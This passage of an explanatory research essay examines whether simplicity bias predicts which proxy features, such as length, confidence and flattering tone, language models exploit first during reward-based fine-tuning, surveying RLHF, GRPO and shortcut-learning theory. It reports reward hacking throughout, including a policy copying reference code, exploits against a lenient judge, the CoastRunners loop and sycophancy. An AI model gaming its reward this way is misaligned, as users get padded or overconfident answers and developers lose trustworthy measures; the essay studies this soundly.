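# Does simplicity bias predict which proxy features fine-tuning exploits first?

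## What would it mean to predict a reward hack from simplicity?

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system raises its measured reward without achieving its designers' goal, or while harming that goal. In language models, this often means that answers get longer, tidier and more confident, which raises the score without making the answers better. Length, formatting and stated confidence are proxy features, which are measurable properties of an output that correlate with the intended quality but are not the quality itself.

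Simplicity bias is a more general finding that neural networks tend to learn simple functions of their input before complex ones, or instead of them. If "long" is simpler than "correct", this bias might let a developer predict before training which proxy feature a model will exploit first. Whether it does depends on how fine-tuning works.

### How fine-tuning produces an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that then turns this text predictor into something that answers questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used on GPT-3, and many later pipelines are variations on it. In the supervised fine-tuning step, the model learned to imitate example answers that contractors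 wrote, using about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. These rankings are the preference data. A second network, the reward model, learned from them to give any answer a single number. Its training takes pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, the preferred one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

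$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Nothing in the formula concerns the reason a person preferred an answer, so if longer answers win slightly more often than they lose, giving credit for length lowers the loss. The scores that come out are a rough guide at best. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 69.6% of the time.

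Then comes reinforcement learning. The model being trained now goes by the name of policy, because the mathematics treats it as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process can drift a long way from sensible text, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty and maximised

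$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the current policy with how likely it was under the supervised model at the start. The average of its logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence "KL penalty", and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the supervised model is penalized. The penalty is much larger for patterns that were rare at the start than for those that were already common. Suppose a pattern ends up in 90% of answers. Each answer with the pattern has a log ratio of about 2.2 if the pattern began in 10% of answers, and about 9.1 if it began in one in ten thousand.

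Developers have since weakened this penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, used a $\beta$ of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same lab's account of its reasoning model, used 0.001. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind much of the recent evidence on reward hacking. Older methods train an extra network to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

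$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

which sets how strongly the update reinforces it. Take a group of eight in which each answer earns either 1 or 0. If only one answer earns the reward, its advantage is about 2.5. If seven do, each gets about 0.35. If all eight score alike, the advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

When the task is too hard for the policy, this arithmetic can reinforce a reward hack. In *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write code for graphics processors, a small model began copying the reference implementation instead of writing its own. When none of the sampled programs was a correct original, the copies were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and the normalisation amplified them.

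For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward. Elsewhere, developers use a reward model or a judge, which is a language model that grades outputs directly. *DeepSeek-R1* used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and reward models for general ones. Its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

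### An assistant with four ways to score

Suppose developers want an assistant to give good answers, and they train it with a learned reward model whose scores correlate with length, warm tone, stated confidence and correctness. When users ask why their bread did not rise, the assistant can raise its score by naming the right cause more often. It can also do so by adding three paragraphs about yeast, opening with a kind word about home baking, or deleting "probably".

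Length is the best documented of the four. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets and found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs. That preference is fairly mild, but the reward model amplified it. On WebGPT, the question-answering dataset where the preference was mildest, the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes reward models as treating confidence as a sign of quality, which pushes policies to replace hedged answers with confident ones regardless of actual certainty.

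Real features are messier than this list. Some of the reward for length is deserved, since a two-word answer may leave out what the user needed. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which optimising a policy to exploit only length also increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and vice versa. If two proxy features rise together, there may be no clear answer to which came first.

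A proxy feature can enter this system at two points: the reward model can learn to score it, and the policy can learn to produce it. A feature that is easy for one network to learn may not be easy for the other. A reward model might readily learn to favor elegant verse that the policy can hardly write, while the policy could easily start every answer with a greeting and get no reward for it. Singhal and colleagues traced most of the problem with length to the reward model. When they changed the reinforcement learning step, outputs were often shorter than under standard training but still longer than at the start.

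A reward signal that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about mythical creatures, and the models learned to write about goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and further training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company responded by removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data.

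### Shortcuts and reward hacks

The reward model's problem is an old one in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training images in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify them by position, so it passes any test built the same way but drops to guessing once the shapes move. A more worrying example in the paper is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

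All these classifiers learn from a fixed dataset, so the proportion of stars in the top right corner is the same at the thousandth step as at the first, whatever the network does. A reward model also learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. Theorists have mostly worked out the order in which networks learn features for fixed data like this.

A policy generates its own training data, so it can exploit a flaw in the reward only if it samples an answer that triggers the flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a judge that accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of mathematics problems. Typing one character is about as simple as an exploit can be, yet an ordinary policy trained against this judge produced any of 14 known exploit patterns only 5 times in 76,800 answers, and no exploit took hold. Policies also have a feedback loop that classifiers lack. Once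 a policy samples a rewarded pattern, the update makes that pattern more common, so it collects more reward.

The best-known reward hack shows that a policy can behave very differently from anything its designers pictured. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race.

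*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every useful reward is therefore hackable in principle, but this result doesn't predict which hack will appear or when. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a workable definition needs a proxy that was reasonable to begin with and a threshold of true reward below which a policy counts as hacking. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

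By that standard, an assistant whose answers double in length but stay equally accurate has not hacked its reward. A looser definition, in which reward rises and the intended quality does not, is more useful for studying which features fine-tuning exploits first, because padding may well start before it does any damage.

### Three claims that sound like one

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that producing verbosity and deferential formatting is easier than improving the underlying reasoning, so the optimiser shifts probability towards them. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to read it as any of three different claims, each of which could be true without the others.

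The ordering claim is that policies acquire simple correlates before competence. In the bread example, length, warmth and confidence should climb while accuracy is still flat. The test should measure change from the start of training, since a pretrained model may already know a lot about bread. A run in which accuracy improves first and the proxies move later would count against the claim. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports something close to this in a model that was rewarded by a weak evaluator and also scored by a stricter one. Honest solutions dominated early. The share passing the strict evaluator peaked at 0.49 near step 100, and sustained hacking began only around step 164. The strict pass rate eventually fell to 0.12 while the weak one climbed to 0.86. Gaming an evaluator is more complex than padding an answer, so the ordering claim could still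 hold for length or tone.

The prediction claim is more demanding. It requires a measure of simplicity, taken before training, to predict which exploit comes first. The claim fails if the measure predicts length and the model exploits confidence first. It also fails, less obviously, if the measure is right but some quantity unrelated to simplicity predicts just as well. Exposure, the rate at which a pattern earns undeserved reward at the start of training, is a serious rival of this kind. Lyu and colleagues use it to forecast first exploits, and it contains no term for simplicity. Simple patterns may tend to have high exposure, in which case the simplicity measure would need to improve on predictions made from exposure alone.

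A fair test also requires researchers to define its terms in advance. They must list the candidate features, and it is doubtful that anyone would have listed "mentions goblins". They must specify how to measure simplicity, because almost any exploit can be called simple after it has emerged first. They also need a threshold for "first". Researchers call the step at which an exploit crosses this threshold the onset, but they set the threshold at very different levels. Lyu and colleagues count an exploit once its rate has been five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) requires at least half of all sampled answers to be hacks. An exploit that crosses the lower threshold first can be overtaken before any exploit reaches the higher one, so the exploit that counts as first in a run could depend on the definition used.

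The prevention claim is that knowing the order in which exploits will appear lets a developer stop the hack. It would fail if blocking the predicted exploit just moved the policy to the next one, with no gain in real quality, or if a general precaution worked equally well without the forecast. The claim could hold even if simplicity is not the right predictor. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to earlier training runs and used its forecasts to choose the order of training problems. Training then ran 96.6% longer before hacking took over. This delay is useful, but the simulator tracks how often each behaviour occurs and does not measure how simple it is.

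*DeepSeek-R1* gives a less encouraging example. DeepSeek knew that length was a likely problem, so it built the 66,000 preference pairs for its helpfulness reward model with preferred and rejected answers of comparable length. Reward hacking still occurred, with the reward rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. Perhaps the policy exploited some other feature, or the length bias may have survived the matching. It did survive on one of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, where balancing the pairs by length only lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.67 to 0.62.

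## Why do networks learn some features before others?

The ordering claim seems plausible because of theory about networks that learn from a fixed dataset. Even the simplest version of that theory, which takes a few lines of algebra, shows how a feature can be learned first and still matter less than another by the end of training.

### Two features in a linear model

Suppose a model predicts a quality score $y$ from a shortcut and a task feature, the property the score is supposed to track. The model receives feature $i$ as $a_i z_i$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, and the amplitude $a_i$ sets how large the feature is in the input. The model computes $\hat y = w_1 a_1 z_1 + w_2 a_2 z_2$ with weights that start at zero, so its learned effect for feature $i$ is $c_i = a_i w_i$. The best possible linear prediction is $c_1^* z_1 + c_2^* z_2$.

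Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, lowers the squared loss $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(y-\hat y)^2$ by moving each weight at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)\,a_i z_i\big] = a_i\,(c_i^* - c_i)$$

The other feature drops out because the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying both sides by $a_i$ gives $dc_i/dt = a_i^2(c_i^* - c_i)$, and the solution is

$$c_i(t) = c_i^*\big(1 - e^{-a_i^2 t}\big)$$

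A feature's amplitude affects how fast a model learns it in two ways. A larger input produces a larger gradient, and the same change in the weight has a larger effect on the output. Tripling the amplitude therefore makes the model learn the feature nine times as fast.

If the shortcut has an amplitude $a$ of 3 and a final effect $c^*$ of 0.3, and the task feature has an amplitude of 1 and a final effect of 0.8, then the initial slopes, $a^2c^*$, are 2.7 for the shortcut and 0.8 for the task feature.

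| Time $t$ | Effect of the shortcut | Effect of the task feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The task feature overtakes the shortcut at about $t = 0.46$. The model relies mostly on the shortcut at $t = 0.1$ and mostly on the task feature at $t = 3$. Evidence about which feature a model learns first is therefore not evidence about which one dominates in the end, or vice versa.

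Which feature counts as acquired first depends on the threshold, as does the onset of a reward hack. If "acquired" means an effect of 0.2, the shortcut reaches it at $t = 0.12$ and the task feature at $t = 0.29$. If it means 0.35, the task feature reaches it at $t = 0.58$ and the shortcut never does.

Both features in this derivation are equally simple, since each is one number multiplied by one weight, so simplicity can't explain the order in which they are learned. That order depends on amplitude, a crude form of availability, and on $c^*$, which represents predictivity. If the shortcut's $c^*$ were 0.05, its initial slope would be 0.45 and the task feature would lead from the start.

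The assumption that the features are uncorrelated doesn't fit a proxy feature, which correlates with quality by definition. Suppose instead that the score depends on quality alone, and that length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and three times its amplitude. The final effect of length is zero because it adds nothing beyond quality. Early in training, however, length gains an effect because it correlates with quality. In the solution to the two coupled equations, this effect rises to about 0.23 near $t = 0.28$ and then falls to 0.02 by $t = 3$. A feature that contributes nothing to the score can therefore have the largest effect early in training and almost none later. The effect fades only if the model can detect quality. Otherwise, it settles at 0.3.

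### The neural tangent kernel

Real networks are not linear in their inputs, but a very wide network is approximately linear in its parameters, because each parameter hardly changes during training. Theorists describe such a network with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients at $x$ and $x'$, taken with respect to the parameters. It measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$.

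In the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed throughout training, and the algebra above comes back. Let $v_i$ be an eigenvector of the kernel, a pattern of outputs across the training examples that the kernel stretches by a factor $\lambda_i$ without mixing it with other patterns. For squared loss, labels $Y$, outputs $f$ that start at zero and learning rate $\eta$,

$$\langle v_i, Y - f\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i, Y\rangle$$

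The error along each pattern decays exponentially, with $\eta\lambda_i$ in place of the two-feature model's $a_i^2$. An eigenfunction is the same kind of pattern extended from the training examples to all possible inputs. Under this theory, someone could compute the kernel before training, rank its eigenfunctions from largest to smallest eigenvalue, and expect the network to learn them in that order. But this calculation does not identify the eigenfunctions as familiar features such as length.

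Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, tried to identify which features networks learn first. They proved their main results for linear networks on clustered data. In that setting, the eigenvalue of a direction grows with the share of examples in the cluster it points to and with the distance of that cluster's centre from the origin. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for shortcuts, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. Bird and background match in the large clusters, so the network learns directions that fit those clusters first. The explanation again depends on how common a pattern is, and not directly on how simple it is.

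Lim and colleagues defined availability as how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel's top eigenvectors, and measured it in ordinary networks. They compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which assign each example to the class that its shortcut feature predicts. After 1,000 updates under squared loss, the shortcut labels were better aligned than the true labels on all four datasets they tabulated. The gap was 0.083 on Colored-MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its class, and 0.012 on Patched-MNIST, where a small patch in the corner does. It was 0.018 on Waterbirds and 0.026 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women. The Waterbirds result is weak under cross-entropy loss, where the gap was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045 across five runs.

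The measure did change as expected under interventions. Widening the corner patch from one pixel to seven raised its availability. Pretraining could reverse which feature was more available. On photographs of dogs and cats in which fur colour predicted the label, the shortcut was more available to a network without pretraining, while the true label was more available to a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats.

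This still falls short of the forecast that the prediction claim needs, because Lim and colleagues found the shortcut labels for the real photographs by hand, after looking at the trained networks' test-set predictions. They also report a failure when several shortcuts compete. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. It began by classifying every bird as a landbird, since most were. "Always landbird" had become another shortcut, and the true labels resembled it more than the background did. The background therefore scored lower on availability than the true labels, and the network learned it more slowly at first, but the network's later predictions followed the background more closely than the true labels. Several shortcuts also compete when an assistant's reward model favours length, warmth and confidence at once.

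### Spectral bias

An older account of learning order, *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018), ranks how simple functions are by their frequency. A sum of sine waves can reproduce almost any function of a single number, and their frequencies describe how quickly the function's value changes with the input. A gentle slope across the whole range is mostly low-frequency, while a function that flips between two values at every small step is high-frequency.

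In their basic experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles over the interval and the fastest with 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. This fits the two-feature model. A wave's height in the target is its $c^*$, and they tracked each wave as a fraction of that height, so their measurements showed only the speed of learning, which depended on frequency. They also found that randomly disturbing the trained weights damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones, which suggests that high frequencies need parameters that fit together precisely.

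The frequency definition is hard to apply even to images. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and computing frequencies over 784 dimensions is impractical. Rahaman and colleagues instead used the eigenfunctions of a standard kernel, which look like sine waves of increasing frequency. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) states the bias for eigenfunctions in general, with sine waves as one case. This brings spectral bias close to the kernel account and makes "simple" depend on the network. For example, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that two-layer networks without bias terms (the constants that a network normally adds to its weighted sums) can learn a function of frequency 4 but not one of frequency 3 or any higher odd frequency. With the constants added, they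 can learn the odd frequencies too.

The shape of the data also matters. When Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs along a flower-shaped curve, adding petals made high frequencies easier to learn. This is because the network learns a function over the whole plane containing the curve, and a function that oscillates rapidly along the curve can vary quite slowly across the plane.

This makes frequency hard to define for text. The definition requires an input that can change by a small amount, but tokens are discrete, and the numbers that index them are arbitrary. A language model does turn tokens into vectors, called embeddings, in a continuous space. However, training determines where those vectors go, so the distances between them depend on the model, and the petals example shows how much this geometry matters.

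Calling length a low-frequency feature is a reasonable analogy, but it becomes a prediction only once someone has fixed a way to measure distance between answers. Counting edits does not settle which features are smooth. Changing one word of the answer about bread barely alters its length, while changing "dead yeast" to "live yeast" can make a correct diagnosis wrong, which suggests that length is smooth and correctness is jagged. But most one-word edits leave correctness unchanged, and deleting "probably" abruptly changes stated confidence.

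*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) confirmed the bias in modern image classifiers. But changes to training that improved accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples, which also complicates the idea that slower variation is better.

### Functions and statistics of increasing complexity

Between 2019 and 2024, three sets of experiments defined "simple first" without relying on sine waves. They are now the standard background for claims about simplicity bias, though later work has qualified the findings of each.

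Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. They asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Let $F$ be the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's prediction and $Y$ the true label. Their measure is

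$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

where $I(F;Y)$ is the information that the network's prediction carries about the label, and $I(F;Y \mid L)$ is the part that remains for someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction. They took the reading at the point where the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. On one task built from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information. A random classifier that was equally informative about the label accounted for 31%. The network went on to learn more complex functions but kept the part that the linear classifier explained.

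In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested which statistics of the data a network learns first. They built imitations of CIFAR-10 that preserved some of its statistics and discarded others. The simplest drew each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same average image and pixel covariances as the real class. For about 50 steps, a network trained on these images did as well on real photographs as a network trained on real photographs. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with images from a more realistic generator, and about 2,000 with the most realistic set. Apparently the network uses averages and covariances first, and more complex statistics make a difference only later.

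Their simplest model shows that these two kinds of simplicity don't always change together. A single artificial neuron can only draw a straight boundary, so its function never becomes more complex, but the boundary still turned during training as higher-order statistics began to affect it. A network pretrained on ImageNet also went through the same sequence on CIFAR-10, only faster. This gives some support for applying these ideas to fine-tuning, although the pretrained network was still learning to classify photographs from a fixed dataset.

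In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training on real data and testing on altered data. They changed photographs of one class so that their averages and covariances matched those of another, while a person would still recognise the original object. After about 1,000 training steps, one architecture assigned more than 40% of the altered images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By the end of training the effect had shrunk, often to below the level expected from guessing.

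Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks keep what they learn early. This is compatible with a network becoming less reliant on linear cues, because the two results measure different things. A network can continue to classify correctly the images that a linear classifier gets right, even after linear cues on their own no longer mislead it. The second measurement is more interesting for proxy features because it bears on whether a feature learned early still drives behaviour when other evidence contradicts it.

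Belrose and colleagues also applied the idea to text. They proved that n-gram frequencies, the rates at which single tokens and short sequences of tokens occur, correspond exactly to the averages, covariances and higher-order statistics in the image experiments. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, on nonsense text that reproduced only these frequencies. The models' error reached a low first on text with realistic single-token frequencies, then on text with realistic token-pair frequencies. Both lows came between steps 64 and 256, after which the error rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The second fall seems to come from in-context learning, as the larger models learned to pick up the statistics of a passage while processing it.

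Later work supports the early part of this story in language models but questions its explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study training as it happens, cites evidence from Chang and Bergen that language models form a subnetwork for predicting token pairs early in training. It also raises the possibility that networks favour disproportionately frequent patterns, and that the most frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. The cluster result of Lim and colleagues fits that explanation. If it is right, networks could learn a common but complicated pattern before a rare simple one, and a ranking by simplicity would get the order wrong. The cleanest test would vary the frequency and complexity of patterns independently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers seldom manipulate training data at realistic scale because of the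 cost.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) analyses networks whose internal features change during training, and finds that they learn a target in stages, with long plateaus between sudden improvements. They quickly learn a component that builds on inputs they already use, but one that requires several new inputs at once can take much longer. How hard a feature is to learn therefore depends partly on what the network has already learned, whereas in the kernel account each feature is learned independently.

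The order in which features are learned also depends on the network. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured how well various models could tell pairs of image classes apart, and found that the ranking from easy to hard changed from one model to another. The distance between the average images of two classes, which can be measured before training, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.058$). These results suggest that it may be hard to rank proxy features by inspecting the preference data alone.

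### Gradient starvation

In the two-feature model the slow feature always reaches its own final value, because progress on the shortcut leaves its gradient untouched. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, removes that guarantee. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and an output $f$, the margin is $m = yf$, which is large when the network is confident and right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the strength of an example's pull on the output is

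$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

In binary classification with logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 when training begins at a margin of zero, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the shortcut alone brings an example to a margin of 5, that example's gradient for learning the task feature falls to about one seventy-fifth of its original strength. The task feature is as informative as before, but there is little error left to correct.

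*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, and warned that informative but rare features would go unlearned. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined it precisely. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger reduces the trained network's response to $j$. The paper proves that this happens in the kernel regime when two features of unequal strength are slightly entangled in the examples. It also borrows a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book will learn to follow the arrows, after which nothing in training pushes it to learn chess.

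In a small experiment in the same paper, a network had to separate two interlocking groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and drew a sensible curved boundary. Moving the groups apart just enough for a straight line to separate them made the network ignore the vertical axis. Neither longer training, a different optimiser, nor the standard forms of regularisation changed this.

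Other theoretical work has found similar lock-in under different assumptions. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) considers data in which one input coordinate separates the classes perfectly with a linear boundary, while other coordinates separate them just as well but need a more complicated rule. It proves that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if its training converges, ends up relying only on the first coordinate. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) extends the analysis to data that no linear boundary can separate, and finds that the bias can grow stronger late in training. Longer training can therefore strengthen an early preference for the shortcut in these models, whereas it removes that preference in the linear squared-loss model.

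*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs so that no feature can push the margin very high. On a version of Colored-MNIST in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time, a network trained with plain cross-entropy scored 23.7%. Spectral decoupling raised the score to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour, but with less confidence, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it. On CelebA, a network with plain training classified hair colour correctly for 94.6% of people but for only 40.4% of blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training photographs. Spectral decoupling raised the figure for blond men to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

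On Colored-MNIST, however, colour was both easier to learn than the digit's shape and a better predictor of the training labels. Colour matched those labels 80% to 90% of the time, while deliberate label noise limited shape to 75%, so even a learner with no bias towards simplicity would have had good reason to prefer colour. The method's developers also tuned its settings with access to the test conditions, which nobody has when the shortcut is unknown.

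Lim and colleagues dispute that cross-entropy is the whole explanation. They showed that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, a linear network's solution approaches the squared-loss solution, which can itself favour the shortcut. In their model, the final weight on a cluster of examples depends on the cluster's share of the data whenever the clusters are noisy. For example, if the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, one unit from the origin, and the variance within each cluster is 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. So squared loss lets every feature reach its best-fitting value, but on noisy data the best fit may still rely heavily on the shortcut.

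A reward model trained on preference pairs uses the same logistic loss, with the difference between the two answers' scores as the margin, so starvation could happen there too. It would require a shortcut that fits nearly all the pairs, and length alone fits far fewer. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time, which is within the range that Singhal and colleagues measured. A reward model that considers only which answer is longer then minimizes its loss by giving the longer answer a 60% chance of winning. The pull of each pair becomes 0.4 where the longer answer won and 0.6 where it lost, compared with 0.5 at the start, so nearly all the signal about quality remains. A correlate that agreed with 99% of the preferences could cause starvation, since the pull of those pairs would fall to 0.01. Several weaker correlates could also reduce the pull if the reward model learned to combine them.

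## When does an easy feature beat a more reliable one?

In the linear model with squared loss, a shortcut's early lead fades if the task feature predicts the label better, but under gradient starvation it can last. Several groups have tested which features trained networks rely on by building datasets in which a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label. After training, they break the link between one feature and the label and check whether accuracy falls.

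### Networks that rely on one feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) builds each example from 50 numbers. One is a linear feature, positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates the classes. The other 49 are "5-slab" features, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four cuts. The paper counts a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best possible accuracy with it. By this measure the linear feature is the simplest, although each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly.

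The randomisation test replaces a feature's value in each test example with the value from a random example, leaving the rest unchanged. Randomising the linear feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all 49 slab features at once left their accuracy unchanged and barely affected their raw outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a fully connected network trained with 249 slab features and one linear feature. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy once the linear feature was removed. In a dataset with one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, they relied on the 5-slab feature, so a feature only has to be simpler than its competitors for networks to rely on it.

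The same thing happened with images. Each example in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when given only the photographs.

Ignoring a redundant feature does no harm until conditions change. More worryingly, networks ignored the slabs even when these were more accurate than the linear feature. In this version of the experiment, the linear feature is right only 95% of the time, while every 7-slab feature is still perfect. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and randomising the linear feature again reduced their accuracy to chance. An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not recover the five points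 of accuracy that the slabs would have added.

Shah and colleagues also proved a result for a small case, a network with one hidden layer trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise. In a 3-slab feature, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides of it. Examples from the two sides push a weight in opposite directions, so after a short training run the weights on the 3-slab feature have hardly moved from their starting values. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the result as steady gradients for the simple feature and fluctuating ones for the complex feature.

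This total neglect may occur only when the simple feature determines the label by itself. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired each digit with two kinds of photograph, so that a 1 could mean a car or a cat and only the photograph determined which. The trained network used the digit to narrow the options, then the photograph to choose between them. When Du put a 1 beside a dog, a combination absent from training, the network predicted "cat" 99% of the time. A reward model's task is similar, since length alone doesn't determine which of two answers is better. The original MNIST-CIFAR finding is also in some doubt, because *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks on this task do respond to the photograph when the analysis keeps only their top-ranked spectral components.

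### Varying predictivity and availability separately

A network can favor a feature because the feature indicates the training label more reliably or because it is easier to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied these two properties independently, calling the first predictivity and the second availability.

Hermann and colleagues generate synthetic data in which each example has two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve centred at $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, so a larger $\mu$ means higher predictivity. They multiply each number by an amplitude $a$, which serves as its availability, and write it into a 100-number input along its own random direction. An ideal classifier could undo this scaling, so amplitude would not affect it. Some reliance on a predictive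 shortcut is justified, so they define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's.

When the core feature and the shortcut each predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied too heavily on the shortcut if its amplitude was higher. Networks were still biased toward the shortcut when it was right only 85% of the time, if its amplitude was 64 times the core feature's. This bias grew with network depth, and linear networks showed relatively little of it.

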